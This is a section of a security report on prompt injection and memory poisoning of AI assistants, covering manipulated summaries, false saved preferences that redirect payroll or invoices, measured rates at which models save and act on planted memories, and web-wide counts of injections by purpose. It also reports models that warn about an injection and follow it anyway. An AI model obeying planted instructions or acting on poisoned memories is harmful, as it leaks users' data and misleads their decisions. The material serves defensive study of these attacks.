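Giving an answer to someone who will rely on it is also an action. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes a demonstration against Google's Gemini that starts when the attacker sends the victim an email or calendar message. When the victim asks Gemini for a summary, the attacker controls what it says and can use it to give false information at a crucial moment or push the victim into doing something harmful. Gemini doesn't need permission to take the harmful action, because the victim already has that permission.

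Harm from an answer can go into the same threshold formula. If r is the chance that the user acts on a manipulated answer and D is the loss if they do, then H = r·D. In an example invented by Microsoft, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers, then commits millions to the one it recommends because of a planted memory. Suppose Agent A writes such a comparison, r is 0.1 and D is 10,000 units. H is then 1,000, and with the earlier values of s = 0.5 and C = 1, the threshold is about 0.002, compared with 0.5 for the misleading summary of the payroll email. Agent A has the same tools in both cases, so setting the threshold requires information about what the user will do with the answer, which a list of the agent's permissions doesn't provide.

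Microsoft argues that r may be high, because people don't always check an assistant's recommendation as carefully as they would a stranger's advice. r is lower when a user consults other sources, or when an editor in peer review reads several independent reviews.

Counting answers as actions doesn't make them easy to check, though. Ordinary software can compare a recipient with a list of approved addresses, but it has no similar list for checking an opinion of a scientific paper. The system could produce the answer again without the suspicious source and see whether the recommendation changes. This resembles AttriGuard's second run, but AttriGuard excluded attacks that involve no tool call, so its results don't show how well this check would work. Useful facts from a legitimate source should also change the answer, so the system would still have to decide which changes were improper.

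A text screen could remove such an instruction before the model writes anything, but some instructions of this kind are benign. Google searched the public web for injections and found site owners who instructed AI assistants to add useful context to their summaries, which it classed as helpful guidance. Noticing an injection also doesn't always stop a model from following it. When Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise web pages with injections, they found six cases in which a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

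### Text that does harm later

If an assistant has memory, a stranger can influence its later conversations. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

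Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, split such an attack into three steps: the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it. They tested each step separately on models from early 2026. For the later steps, they planted the false memories themselves, so that even models that rarely saved one were fully tested. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions. The last two columns show how often an agent acted on such a memory after being given it.

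| Model | Saved the false memory | Acted on it, related request | Acted on it, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to save the false memory, but once it was saved, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. A model may be much less careful with its own notes than with a stranger's document. A separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one for 94% to 98% of related requests, where it could do the most damage, and for 13% to 18% of unrelated ones.

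The researchers estimate that the attack, with all three steps combined, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. They also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the false memory 24 times. They chose attacks that had already worked, so this test confirms that the attack can work in real products but doesn't measure how often a new one would succeed.

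An agent's vulnerability also depends on the design of its memory system. Yang and colleagues built sequences of tasks from AgentDojo, planted an instruction in a single tool output, and let the agent continue. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, to widely varying degrees. Yang and colleagues also distinguish between an original entry that stays in memory and copies that appear later. If an agent retrieves a false preference and acts on it, a record of that action may become a new memory, which might remain after the original entry is deleted.

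In the earlier example, Agent A read a suspicious email and gained access to payroll a month later. Suppose A can now also send mail, and it saved a thief's address from that email as the auditors' new address. Its user then asks it to send the auditors this month's payroll file. When A read the email, the system could detect that a stranger had written it, but A had no permission that made the address dangerous. When A tries to send the file, the system can detect the danger, but the address comes from A's own memory. A check that accepts addresses from trusted sources would let A send the file to the thief if it treated memory as trusted.

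Checks at reading time and at action time therefore each miss something unless the memory records who wrote the original text. With that record, the later check could flag the address as a stranger's claim and prompt the user to confirm it. Storing p with any text derived from an email, as suggested earlier, would help in the same way.

The system can also check memories before they are saved. If the assistant saves a memory by calling a tool, that call is a pending action, so the system could ask the user before saving anything that came from an outside source. Some products use a separate program that writes memories after reading the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that a defence then can't intervene during the conversation, and that the program has already read the planted text by the time the defence runs.

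*MemPoison* (2026) reports that filters that check records as they are saved to memory work much less well when the harm comes from several records combined, or when a record does nothing until a particular situation arises. For example, one note could give a new address for the auditors, and another could say that the auditors should receive payroll every month. Each note looks like routine office information. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, and that agents designed to save and retrieve more are easier to exploit.

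Defences at reading time did better against Pulipaka and colleagues' attacks, which plant a whole instruction in one document. With carefully optimised warnings added to its instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of memories meant to change how it behaves in conversation, down from 95.0%. The share rose to 64.6% when the attacker could adapt to the warnings. The researchers also had language models scan documents for planted text before the assistant read them, and the best scanner scored above 0.96 at locating it. This kind of scanning is useful because it doesn't require information about what the agent may do later, which may not be available when the document is scanned.

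### How often attackers try

A single case report can prove that a stranger's text can lead to a harmful result, but it doesn't show how many people try the attack or how often it works. Researchers also look for serious flaws in widely used products, so their cases overrepresent attacks that would do a lot of damage.

The best measurement of real attempts comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched public web pages and produced the estimate, cited earlier, of 8 affected pages per million. They added results from two services that scan internet servers, for a total of 15,387 confirmed injections. They then sorted the injections by purpose, allowing more than one purpose per injection.

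| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Attempts to promote something outnumbered attempts to steal data by more than 100 to 1. The promotional attempts included 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to help a job candidate. Most injections on the public web are therefore meant to influence what a model writes, and a permission check on tool calls would do little to stop them. But these counts don't measure harm, and a thousand slanted product descriptions could do less damage than one leaked payroll file.

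In a similar search, Google also found few attempts to steal data and little sophistication. The number of malicious injections it detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the absolute increase could be small.

Both searches show that injections are hard to recognise by wording alone. Most of the matches in Google's first search were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. In their main collection of web pages, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 12,075 of 27,860 matches as real injections. Phrase lists can also miss injections in other languages. A site could hide an injection from the crawlers that collect pages for such searches by showing it only to AI agents.

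Microsoft looked for planted recommendations in email traffic, which the web searches didn't cover. Over 60 days, it found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Microsoft doesn't say how many emails it examined, so the figures don't give a rate. It looked for links that open an AI assistant, so a plausible message asking for payroll wouldn't have been counted.

An attack like EchoLeak needs only one email to one company, and a search of public web pages would never find it. The 13 attempts at data theft are good evidence that such attempts were rare on the pages searched, but little evidence of how often attackers write to agents that can open private files such as payroll records.
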